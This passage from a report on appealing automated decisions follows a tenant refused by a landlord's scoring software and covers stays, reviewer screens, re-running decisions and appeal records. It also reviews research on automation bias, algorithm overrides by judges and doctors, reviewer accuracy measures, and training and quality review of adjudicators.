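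In their appeals, the participants questioned the decision itself, but also the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. They could not have raised these broader objections on a form that accepts only factual corrections.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, asked social media users to design a better appeal process. Their ideas concerned representation, communication and compassion. Users considered direct contact with a human moderator an important part of communication, which is one reason to put a person's name and phone number on the landlord's status page. These studies all concern social media, where people usually have less at stake than a home.

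### Suspending the decision

In software, a stay is a status that other systems have to check before they act. When the tenant submits the form on February 15, the refusal changes from "final" to "suspended". The landlord's website must then not list the apartment, the automatic letter about returning the keys must not go out, and the leasing system must block a new contract for that unit. If the status exists only in the appeals system, a reviewer could be reading the tenant's letter while a colleague shows the apartment to someone else.

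Colorado's 45-day review period would end on April 1, the day after the lease ends, so the stay should last until the tenant has the result and a few days to act on it. The stay should continue automatically if the landlord's review is late. The tenant keeps paying rent in the meantime, which limits the landlord's losses.

Some decisions allow a partial stay. The tenant asked for a $2,500 deposit, when other tenants had paid as little as $1,500, could pay $1,500 and move in while the reviewer considered the remaining $1,000. An online platform could keep an account closed to new posts but let the owner download their files.

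Delaying a decision is much easier than undoing it. In one example from the August draft, a bank's notice gives the date on which it will send a credit card debt to collectors. The bank only has to wait if the customer appeals before that date, but afterwards it has to recover the file and may not be able to repair the damage to the customer's credit. Organisations could avoid many disputes about stays by choosing an effective date that leaves time for an appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe an earlier safeguard in Australia, where good practice is to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond first. With such a warning, the tenant could have sent the letter before the landlord refused.

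If the landlord refuses a stay, the software should require a reason and the name of the person responsible. Otherwise a busy office can refuse one by leaving the box unticked.

### The reviewer's screen

The order in which the reviewer sees things matters, because whatever comes first tends to set the question. For the tenant's appeal, the screen could work like this:

1. The reviewer reads the tenant's objection and opens the letter.
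2. The reviewer sees the decision record without the score, with any changes since February 1 marked.
3. The reviewer writes a provisional decision and a short reason.
4. The software reveals the score, the threshold and the property manager's reasons.
5. The reviewer makes the final decision and explains any change of mind.

The third step hides the system's output so that reviewers don't start from it, though only experiments can show whether they decide better as a result. The software can't hide everything. A reviewer hearing an appeal against a refusal already knows that the score was below 60, and the tenant may well quote it. But the software can hide how far below 60 the score was and how confidently the system labelled the tenant a poor risk. When the complaint is that the system malfunctioned, the reviewer needs the output from the start, so the software should allow that exception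 and log it.

Each fact on the screen should link back to its source. Lyons and colleagues cite Hirsch and others, who recommend explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace the output in their work on a system that assesses psychotherapists. For the landlord, clicking on "three violations" should open the three original entries and show who made them.

The software should show the system's known limits beside the facts they affect. For example, a warning that the score ignores the results of investigations should appear next to the violations, because it is easy to miss in a manual. Under the August draft, developers were to give deployers instructions for finding the main factors behind a particular output, where appropriate. A company that built its product on someone else's model also had to pass on the original developer's documents. The landlord's software would have nothing to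 display without these instructions and documents.

Researchers have tried adding other explanations to such screens. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people, recruited online, each make parole decisions in three ways, in varying order: alone, with AI assistance, and with AI assistance plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. According to the title, the explanations made the decisions fairer. This is encouraging for decisions made with software, but the participants were not hearing appeals. An explanation of how fairly a system treats people would not have revealed that the landlord's database lacked the results of investigations.

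Reviewers also need to be able to gather evidence that isn't in the file. The tenant's reviewer might call the investigator, ask the office for its emails or request another document from the tenant, and the screen should have a button for each. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyses 27 appeals from an online retail business, of which 19 succeeded. Reviewers took an average of 4.89 investigative steps and recorded 15.68 facts in the successful appeals, compared with 2.00 steps and 11.67 facts in the others.

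The paper concludes that overturning a decision takes much deeper investigation. That is plausible, but only eight appeals failed, and reviewers may have to document more before approving an appeal. Two steps may also have been enough to show that some of the failed appeals were hopeless. A landlord could still use step counts to choose which rejected appeals to review again, starting with those where the reviewer checked nothing outside the file.

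Finally, the reviewer's decision has to take effect. If the "renew" button only sends an email to the leasing office, the lease can lapse while the email sits unread. The button should create the renewal offer, remove the "poor risk" label wherever the landlord has copied it, and notify any screening company that received the label. The appeal should stay open until all of these changes are confirmed in each system. The landlord also has to prevent the next automatic scoring run from refusing the tenant again. If scoring is monthly and the old violations are still in the database, that refusal would come within a month.

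### Routing and deadlines

An appeal like the tenant's should go to a reviewer who can judge evidence about tenancies. An appeal from a tenant with a spotless record and a score of 45 should go to someone who also understands the software. An objection to the rule should go both to a reviewer, who can make an exception for one tenant, and to someone who can change the policy for everyone, since the reviewer usually cannot.

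The software can easily use the decision record to check potential reviewers for basic conflicts of interest. It can exclude the manager who approved the refusal and anyone who reports to that manager. It should also exclude the employee who logged the violations, who did not make the decision but would have to admit to any omissions from the log. If nobody is left to review the case, as might happen at a small company, the software should flag it for an outside reviewer.

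Most queues handle cases in order of arrival, which is wrong for appeals. The software should record both the legal deadline and the date the person would suffer the harm, and treat the earlier one as the due date. For the tenant, that is March 31, not April 1. Alarms should go first to the reviewer and then, with perhaps ten days left, to a manager who can reassign the case. The manager should be able to see that the appeal is late but not to suggest how to decide it.

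### Running the decision again

Once the landlord accepts the letter, it can rerun the system with one violation instead of three. It should use the same version and threshold as on February 1, so that the corrected data are the only difference. The score rises to 75 and the tenant passes.

Suppose the landlord had raised the threshold to 80 in the meantime. The tenant would fail again, even though a correct record would have secured the lease in February. The fair comparison is with what the landlord would have decided in February, which requires access to the old version of the software. A developer that runs the software on its own servers may have withdrawn that version. The contract should require the developer to keep old versions for as long as people can appeal. If the old version is unavailable, a reviewer will have to decide from the evidence alone.

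Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single new run may reverse or confirm a decision by chance. The landlord should run both the original and the corrected case several times and show the reviewer the spread of results.

Lyons and colleagues ask whether an organisation can make a new decision without an input that it should not have used. This is simple in the landlord's system, where removing a violation adds back 15 points. A more complex model may count an empty field against the person, for example by treating missing rental history as a risk. The reviewer should see how the software handles missing data before relying on the new score. A tenant whose corrected score is still too low should also be able to have a person consider the case, because accurate data do not settle every objection.

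### The appeal record

The landlord should keep the record of the appeal separate from the record of the original decision, but link the two, so that the outcome of the appeal never overwrites the evidence of what went wrong.

| Field | Entry for the tenant |
|---|---|
| Request | Received February 15 through the online form |
| Objection | The tenant's own words, with two violations marked as wrong |
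| Evidence | Letter closing the investigation, and how the reviewer verified it |
| Stay | In force from February 15, with the systems that confirmed it |
| Reviewer | Name, training, authority and result of the conflict check |
| Steps taken | Documents opened, calls made and times |
| Provisional decision | Renew, written before the reviewer saw the score |
| New run | Version, threshold, corrected data and score of 75 |
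| Final decision | Renew, with reasons that address the letter |
| Remedy | Renewal offer sent, label removed, dates of confirmation |
| Cause | No field for the results of investigations |

In the rulemaking comment that Contestability published, Thornhill asks for records made at the time that show what the human decision-maker considered. Logs of when the reviewer opened each document help, but a reviewer can leave a letter open without reading it. Written reasons that mention the letter's contents are better evidence that the reviewer read it.

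The last field helps other tenants. The landlord can search its decision records for everyone it refused who had at least one violation on file, then add 15 points for each violation and see who would reach 60. For example, someone refused with a score of 45 and one violation would reach it. Staff then look up how the investigations ended for these people and reopen the refusals that relied on dismissed accusations. The search takes minutes because the landlord saved the data, version and threshold on the day of each decision. Looking up the investigations takes longer because staff have to read the results in letters and emails.

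## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Good software can show the reviewer the tenant's letter and hide the score for a while, but the reviewer still has to notice that the refusal was wrong. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from first decisions, where a professional considers a case alongside a machine's advice, rather than from appeals.

### Why people miss them

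*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, attributes two kinds of error to automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes the first kind by turning the tenant down because the score is 45, and the second by never asking how the investigation ended because the screen doesn't show one.

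The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey traced the bias to attention in a 2010 review that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. Busy people give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An appeals office can easily discourage corrections by accident if, for instance, it lets reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but asks for a page of reasons to overturn it.

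Deferring to the machine can also be a sensible way for staff to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that a mistake was less damaging for judges when they could partly blame the recommendation. A reviewer who confirms a refusal can do the same, but one who overturns it takes all the blame if the tenant stops paying.

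Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one sees. A reviewer who starts from 45 might read the letter, adjust upwards and stop at 55, although someone who started from the corrected record would have reached 75. Software can be anchored too. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false verdict from an earlier check could change the verdict of an AI judge, even though the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts also removed some helpful corrections, so anyone who wants to use a second program to review appeals would have to test for both problems.

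Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. Studies of visual search, the task baggage screeners and radiologists do, show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 files expects to find nothing in the next one and stops looking sooner. If a landlord's software is wrong in 2 per cent of refusals, a manager who signs all of them sees, on average, one mistake in every fifty files. A reviewer who hears appeals will probably see mistakes more often, because people with a reason to complain are more likely to appeal. This is an advantage of appeals over routine sign-off, but it could be lost if many hopeless appeals arrived.

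### Two rates for every reviewer

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 appeals, 300 against wrong decisions and 700 against right ones. Its reviewer overturns 210 of the wrong decisions (70 per cent) and 70 of the right ones (10 per cent). That makes 280 reversals, a reversal rate of 28 per cent.

A reviewer who picked 280 appeals at random and overturned them would have the same reversal rate, but only about 84 of those reversals would correct a mistake, and the other 196 would create one. If an organisation publishes only its reversal rate, outsiders cannot tell these two reviewers apart.

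Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overturns, and the false alarm rate is the share of right decisions the reviewer overturns. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The reviewer's hit rate of 70 per cent becomes 0.52 and the false alarm rate of 10 per cent becomes −1.28, so d' is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. For the random reviewer both rates are 28 per cent, so d' is 0.

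| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overturned | Right decisions overturned | Reversal rate | Mistakes afterwards | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 210 of 300 (70%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 28% | 160 | 1.8 |
| Random | 84 of 300 (28%) | 196 of 700 (28%) | 28% | 412 | 0 |
| Generous | 270 of 300 (90%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 48% | 240 | 1.8 |

The generous reviewer is as good as the careful one at telling right decisions from wrong ones, but requires less proof before overturning a decision. As a result, the generous reviewer leaves 60 fewer wrong refusals in place and overturns 140 more right ones. An organisation should prefer the generous reviewer if a wrong refusal does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong reversal (140 ÷ 60), which seems likely when someone is applying for a home and unlikely when they are applying for a store card.

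To calculate either rate, the organisation needs appeals whose right answer it already knows. It can plant test cases among the real appeals, or have a separate panel investigate a sample thoroughly. The test must include right decisions, since a reviewer who grants every appeal would otherwise score 100 per cent. It should also contain about as many errors as the reviewer normally meets, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Small tests are imprecise. With 50 wrong decisions, a measured hit rate of 70 per cent could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent.

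### Professionals who override a score

The most careful study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large US city. The judges received a report on each defendant with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

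It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to detain someone, because nobody knows what that person would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how often defendants with a given score would miss a court date or be arrested again. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge did not look worse simply for being lenient.

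Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, which makes them roughly equivalent to the random reviewer in the table. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference was therefore probably in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

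All of this is strong evidence against letting people second-guess a prediction by reading a file. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone brings a new fact, because these judges usually decided before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions.

Hiring managers did no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, reports that testing increased the average time new employees stayed by about 15 per cent. Managers who made more exceptions, for instance by hiring from the middle group when a high scorer was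 available, hired people who left sooner. Managers may care about more than how long people stay, so this does not prove that every exception was a mistake. But if they mostly had good private reasons, we would expect at least some of the benefit to show up in how long their hires stayed.

Overrides also change who bears the mistakes. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities. In Virginia, by contrast, judges often overrode a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if followed. An organisation should therefore calculate the two rates separately for different groups of people, as well as for each reviewer.

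### Professionals shown a wrong score

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate with help from a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20. For some time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate certain inputs and display wrong scores, which created a natural test of whether staff catch its mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the correct scores and compares them with the staff's decisions, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

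The tool marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They overrode 34 per cent of all these flags and 43 per cent of the mistaken ones. They were therefore better than chance at spotting the tool's mistakes, but they still investigated 57 per cent of the families it had wrongly flagged.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. This seems to have been justified, because among the families they visited in that band, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others.

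In this study, a "wrong" score was one that differed from the score the tool should have shown, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. The study was also retrospective, so nobody can be sure why the staff did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could hear the call and open the original records, which still held the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The landlord's reviewer has no such records unless somebody supplies the letter.

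Radiologists in a laboratory did far worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the product and chosen its error rate, so the results measure how much wrong suggestions can mislead people, not how often real software misleads them. Unlike the hotline staff, who had a caller, the radiologists also had only the image to go on.

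Discrimination is even harder to spot from a single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The Centre's accounts differ in emphasis. In 2024 the EU Policy Lab wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its 2025 summary stressed that they were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. Both descriptions are consistent with the 55 per cent figure, and under either one the overseers failed to filter out the biased recommendations.

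In a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Their choices reflected the bias that the researchers had built into a simulated AI.

People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Wrong advice misled members of the public in 9.0 per cent of cases and cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Training that teaches reviewers only to distrust the machine may therefore lead them to overturn more right decisions as well as more wrong ones. That would move them from the careful row of the table to the generous one without making them any better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

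### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone (an effect of −0.23 standard deviations), but they usually did better than people alone.

Within that average, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and accuracy fell once people had the final say. So it matters a great deal whether the reviewer knows something the software does not.

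These experiments predate current language models, which also give reasons and sources for their answers. Newer medical trials show large benefits but also a new kind of error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. After judging whether the sources supported the model's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

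The sources had a large effect on whether the physicians kept a right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings of the sources determined which group each case fell into, so one group may have had more of the harder questions. Still, the landlord's reviewer faces a similar problem, because a screen that links "three violations" to three genuine entries makes the score look well supported, even though the entries leave out how the investigation ended.

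Other recent results vary with the task:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, it led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the errors larger.
- In a 2026 trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, doctors adopted a harmful wrong output in 12 cases, or 0.2 per cent, and improved far more often than they got worse.
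- In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from the notes of those who had not. The doctors evidently did not copy it, although some of them may have ignored it.

People follow wrong advice in nearly all of these trials, but how often they do so ranges from almost never to more than half the time. An organisation can't apply a figure from radiology to tenancy appeals, so it has to measure its own reviewers.

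### Deciding before seeing the output

The provisional decision that the reviewer writes before seeing the score is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance on it.

Not all the evidence supports hiding the AI's score until reviewers have recorded their own answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found cognitive forcing strategies ineffective at reducing bias in diagnosis. That trial predates AI advice of this kind, so it is weaker evidence against hiding a score than against cognitive forcing in general. In the dermatology study, all the physicians wrote down an answer first, and some still gave up a correct one. Because none of them saw the model's answer first, the study cannot show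 whether the order helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both improved on ordinary references, but the collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Research on combining opinions gives a stronger reason for reviewers to record their own view before seeing the score. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the people and the models made different mistakes that cancelled out. This only works if the opinions are independent. A reviewer who sees the score first will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the second opinion adds little.

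Having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score also has a drawback, because people may defend what they have written. The physicians in the dermatology study adopted the model's correct answer in only 64 per cent of the cases where their own was wrong. This probably matters less on an appeal, since the machine's output already went into the refusal. An appeals office could test this on its own work by showing the score first in a random half of its test cases, hiding it until the provisional decision in the other half, and comparing how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

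### What a new fact changes

The evidence on overrides may not carry over to appeals. The judges, hiring managers, hotline staff and doctors in these studies were all making first decisions or answering test questions much like them. None was hearing from a person who had been refused and had come back with evidence. The Reddit experiment and the 27 retail cases described earlier do concern real appeals, but they record only what reviewers decided, not whether an independent investigation would have agreed.

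Two tenants could have identical files, each showing three violations, one late payment and a score of 45, even though an investigation cleared one of them of two violations and the other committed all three. No reviewer could tell them apart using only the file, however skilled or unhurried. If 100 tenants of each kind appeal and the reviewer overturns 30 per cent of the refusals, about 30 from each group will succeed, giving a d' of 0.

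Now suppose the tenants can send documents. Eighty-five of the cleared tenants produce a genuine letter, and five of the others get a forged one past the reviewer. If the reviewer overturns the refusal whenever they accept a letter, the hit rate is 85 per cent, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and d' is about 2.7. The same reviewer does better only because they now have information that separates the two groups.

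There is some evidence that reviewers do better when they have information beyond the algorithm's output. The hotline staff had a phone call and original records that the miscalculated score did not reflect. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which algorithmic predictions did not help radiologists on average unless they also received information about the patient's circumstances.

But extra information can also make decisions worse, as it did for the weaker bail judges, who had plenty of it. The letter helps the tenant's reviewer because it bears directly on the mistake and the reviewer can confirm it with a phone call. A moving account of why the rent was late is much more like the information that misled the judges, because the reviewer has to guess what it means for next year. Reviewers will therefore probably do well on disputed facts and less well on disputed predictions. This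 is easy to test by calculating the two rates separately for each kind of appeal, or by removing the person's documents from a random half of a set of test cases.

### Where AI is more accurate than professionals

In some fields AI now judges the same evidence more accurately than people do. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36 per cent of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

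An earlier study by Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center included cases of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed the doctors. The gap of 83 to 36 in the Microsoft study is too large to dismiss, although the study compared its system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and its cases and scores don't show what happens to patients in a hospital.

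This weakens the case for always giving a person the last word on appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses a treatment because a system as good as MAI-DxO has diagnosed a different illness. A physician who rereads the same chart and disagrees is more likely to be wrong than the system is. The findings of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also support this. MAI-DxO gathered new evidence as it worked, which strengthens the case for some automated review.

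The study does not show that other software deserves the same trust. The landlord's system subtracts points for entries in a database, and an excellent diagnostic system does not make that subtraction more reliable. Benchmark diagnoses also have settled answers, whereas the tenant is partly disputing how much one proven violation should count.

Reviewers can still catch mistakes made by a more accurate system. A system that is right 83 per cent of the time is wrong about 17 patients in 100, and a physician who repeats the diagnosis unaided is unlikely to find many of those 17 mistakes. But if a patient writes in to say that the blood test in the file belongs to someone else, the reviewer only has to phone the laboratory to check.

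## How to select, train and staff the reviewers

Reviewers will make that phone call to the laboratory only if they know it is worth making, have time for it, and are confident that overturning the refusal will not count against them. Large public agencies have the most experience of preparing people for this work. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) employs more than a thousand judges to hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 appeals a year from veterans about their benefits. These judges mostly review decisions made by people, but like reviewers of AI decisions, they read long files, weigh new evidence and write reasons.

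### What the job requires

The landlord's reviewer needs to know tenancy law, the landlord's policies, what a normal payment record looks like and how this system goes wrong. Even an experienced housing lawyer would not guess that the database has no field for the results of investigations, so somebody has to tell the reviewer.

The reviewer then has to weigh the evidence and explain the result in writing, which many adjudicators do badly. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that a federal court sent back about 80 per cent of the Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions that veterans appealed to it. About three quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

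The landlord could test candidates for both skills with two closed cases. In one, the letter that clears the tenant would be deep in a long attachment. The other would include a moving story with no bearing on the refusal. A good candidate would act on the letter, not be swayed by the story, and explain both decisions clearly.

It is less obvious where to find suitable reviewers. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a body that advises federal agencies on procedure, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) want the people who check adjudicators' work to have experience of the subject, the respect of their colleagues and a willingness to judge independently. Insiders usually have more expertise but less independence than outsiders, and the same trade-off applies to appeals. A former property manager knows what the violation codes mean but may have spent years trusting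 them, so a team with both insiders and outsiders is probably safest.

Reviewers also need enough standing for others to act on their decisions. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to make reviewers independent, write that independence into job descriptions and reporting lines, and let reviewers influence senior decisions. A junior employee who can renew one lease but cannot get a manager to fix the database meets only part of that standard.

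### A training programme

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Training of New Administrative Law Judges* (2011) describes a three-phase programme. New judges spent about two weeks learning on the job and watching videos, then four weeks in a classroom. After that, an experienced judge mentored them for about six months and was supposed to meet them two or three times a week. Judges new to the agency scheduled at least 15 cases in their first month and added five a month until they reached a full load.

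US immigration judges now get five weeks of initial training, according to *Immigration Judge Training* (2026), a fact sheet from EOIR, the office that runs the immigration courts. They take a law exam after the first week, hear cases under supervision in the fourth and fifth weeks, and have a mentor for at least a year.

A deployer could borrow much of this, but would have to add training on the software. A programme for the landlord might have seven steps:

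| Step | What the reviewer does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Subject rules | Studies tenancy law and the landlord's policies, then takes an exam | Common practice, with little measurement of its effect on accuracy |
| Known failures | Studies the system's past mistakes and learns about automation bias | Training reduces the bias but does not remove it |
| Practice cases | Decides closed cases whose right answers are known | Proposed for appeals |
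| Independent marking | Decides the same case as a colleague, separately, then compares | One randomised trial, in food inspection |
| Feedback | Learns within days what they got right and wrong | Mixed |
| Certification | Passes a test on unseen cases, then decides real appeals under supervision | Proposed |
| Refreshers | Takes a new test when the model, data or threshold changes | Proposed |

The practice cases need reliable answers. If the landlord uses past appeals and treats the old reviewers' decisions as correct, trainees will learn to repeat those reviewers' mistakes. Cases are better when a later investigation settled the facts, or when several experienced people with all the evidence independently reached the same result.

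The certification test should measure both accuracy rates described earlier. It can identify serious weaknesses but cannot rank candidates precisely. Someone who catches 70 per cent of mistakes in the long run could easily catch from 10 to 18 of the 20 mistakes in a test. This imprecision is a good reason to follow the test with supervised work.

Reviewers need refresher training because they learn to spot the errors that a particular version of a system tends to make. Suppose the developer adds the missing field for investigations, but the new version misreads partial payments as late ones. Reviewers trained on the old version would still check for the old error and could miss the new one. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's summary of a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends training with realistic scenarios and warns that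 reviewers may need retraining after a model is updated.

Agencies have rarely tested whether such programmes produce better decisions. The SSA's inspector general surveyed 287 new judges about their training, and 98 per cent of those who replied found it helpful. That is encouraging, but judges can find a course helpful and still miss errors. The survey was more useful for finding gaps in delivery. Thirteen judges had not completed the first phase because their offices gave them too little guidance, and 16 were unhappy with the mentoring because they had no mentor or one with little time. One judge suggested giving mentors a lighter caseload, which seems necessary for the mentoring to happen.

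### A check that did not improve decisions

The best evidence on whether checking adjudicators' work improves it comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. A team of full-time attorneys read these drafts and wrote to the judge about any legal error, so that the judge could correct it before the decision went out. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good on average, so any later difference between them would be due to the review.

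In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board. With so many cases, a large benefit would probably have shown up in the results.

The researchers blame the programme's design. The team was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and every error it recorded lowered that rate. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford institute where Ho works, the Board counted errors very leniently and reported accuracy of 91 to 95 per cent. At those rates the team found errors in fewer than one draft in ten, so even perfect corrections would have left most of the reviewed drafts unchanged.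 A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them. Appealed decisions are not a random sample, but such a high figure makes it unlikely that the team was catching most serious mistakes.

Later audits found further weaknesses. Curda reported that the attorneys looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", that judges could ignore their memos, and that the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the drafts. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page with later updates on the audit, notes that the Board has since changed part of this by asking judges in each memo whether they will make the correction, and that most say yes. That is an improvement, although a judge's promise to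 correct a draft does not show that the final decision was right.

The study tested only one way of checking drafts, so it is not evidence against training or feedback in general. It does suggest that an organisation should not ask the same team both to find mistakes and to produce a flattering statistic. The method is easy to copy. A landlord could have an experienced colleague check a random tenth of its reviewers' drafts, then ask an outside panel to decide a sample of cases from each group, checked and unchecked, without knowing which is which.

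### Peer review and feedback

Peer review has produced better results, though in a very different job. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with food safety inspectors in the county that includes Seattle. Half the staff spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two inspectors recorded violations separately, then discussed where they differed. They disagreed about 60 per cent of the time. The department used these disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions.

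Inspectors in the peer review group later recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations in their ordinary solo inspections than the control group, and differed less from one another. Ho writes in an article about the trial that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations. The trial is strong evidence that peer review makes people more consistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because nobody knew the true number of violations in each kitchen. The reluctant inspectors may have become better at spotting problems or merely stricter about the ones they already saw.

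The landlord could have two reviewers decide the same appeal separately and then compare their reasons. If one relied on the letter and the other never opened it, they would quickly find the oversight. If both read it but disagreed about whether one proven violation justifies ending a lease, the landlord would know that its policy is unclear. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that a group of colleagues can also settle on the same wrong reading of the rules and approve each other's mistakes, so somebody outside the group should check a few of the cases on which reviewers agree.

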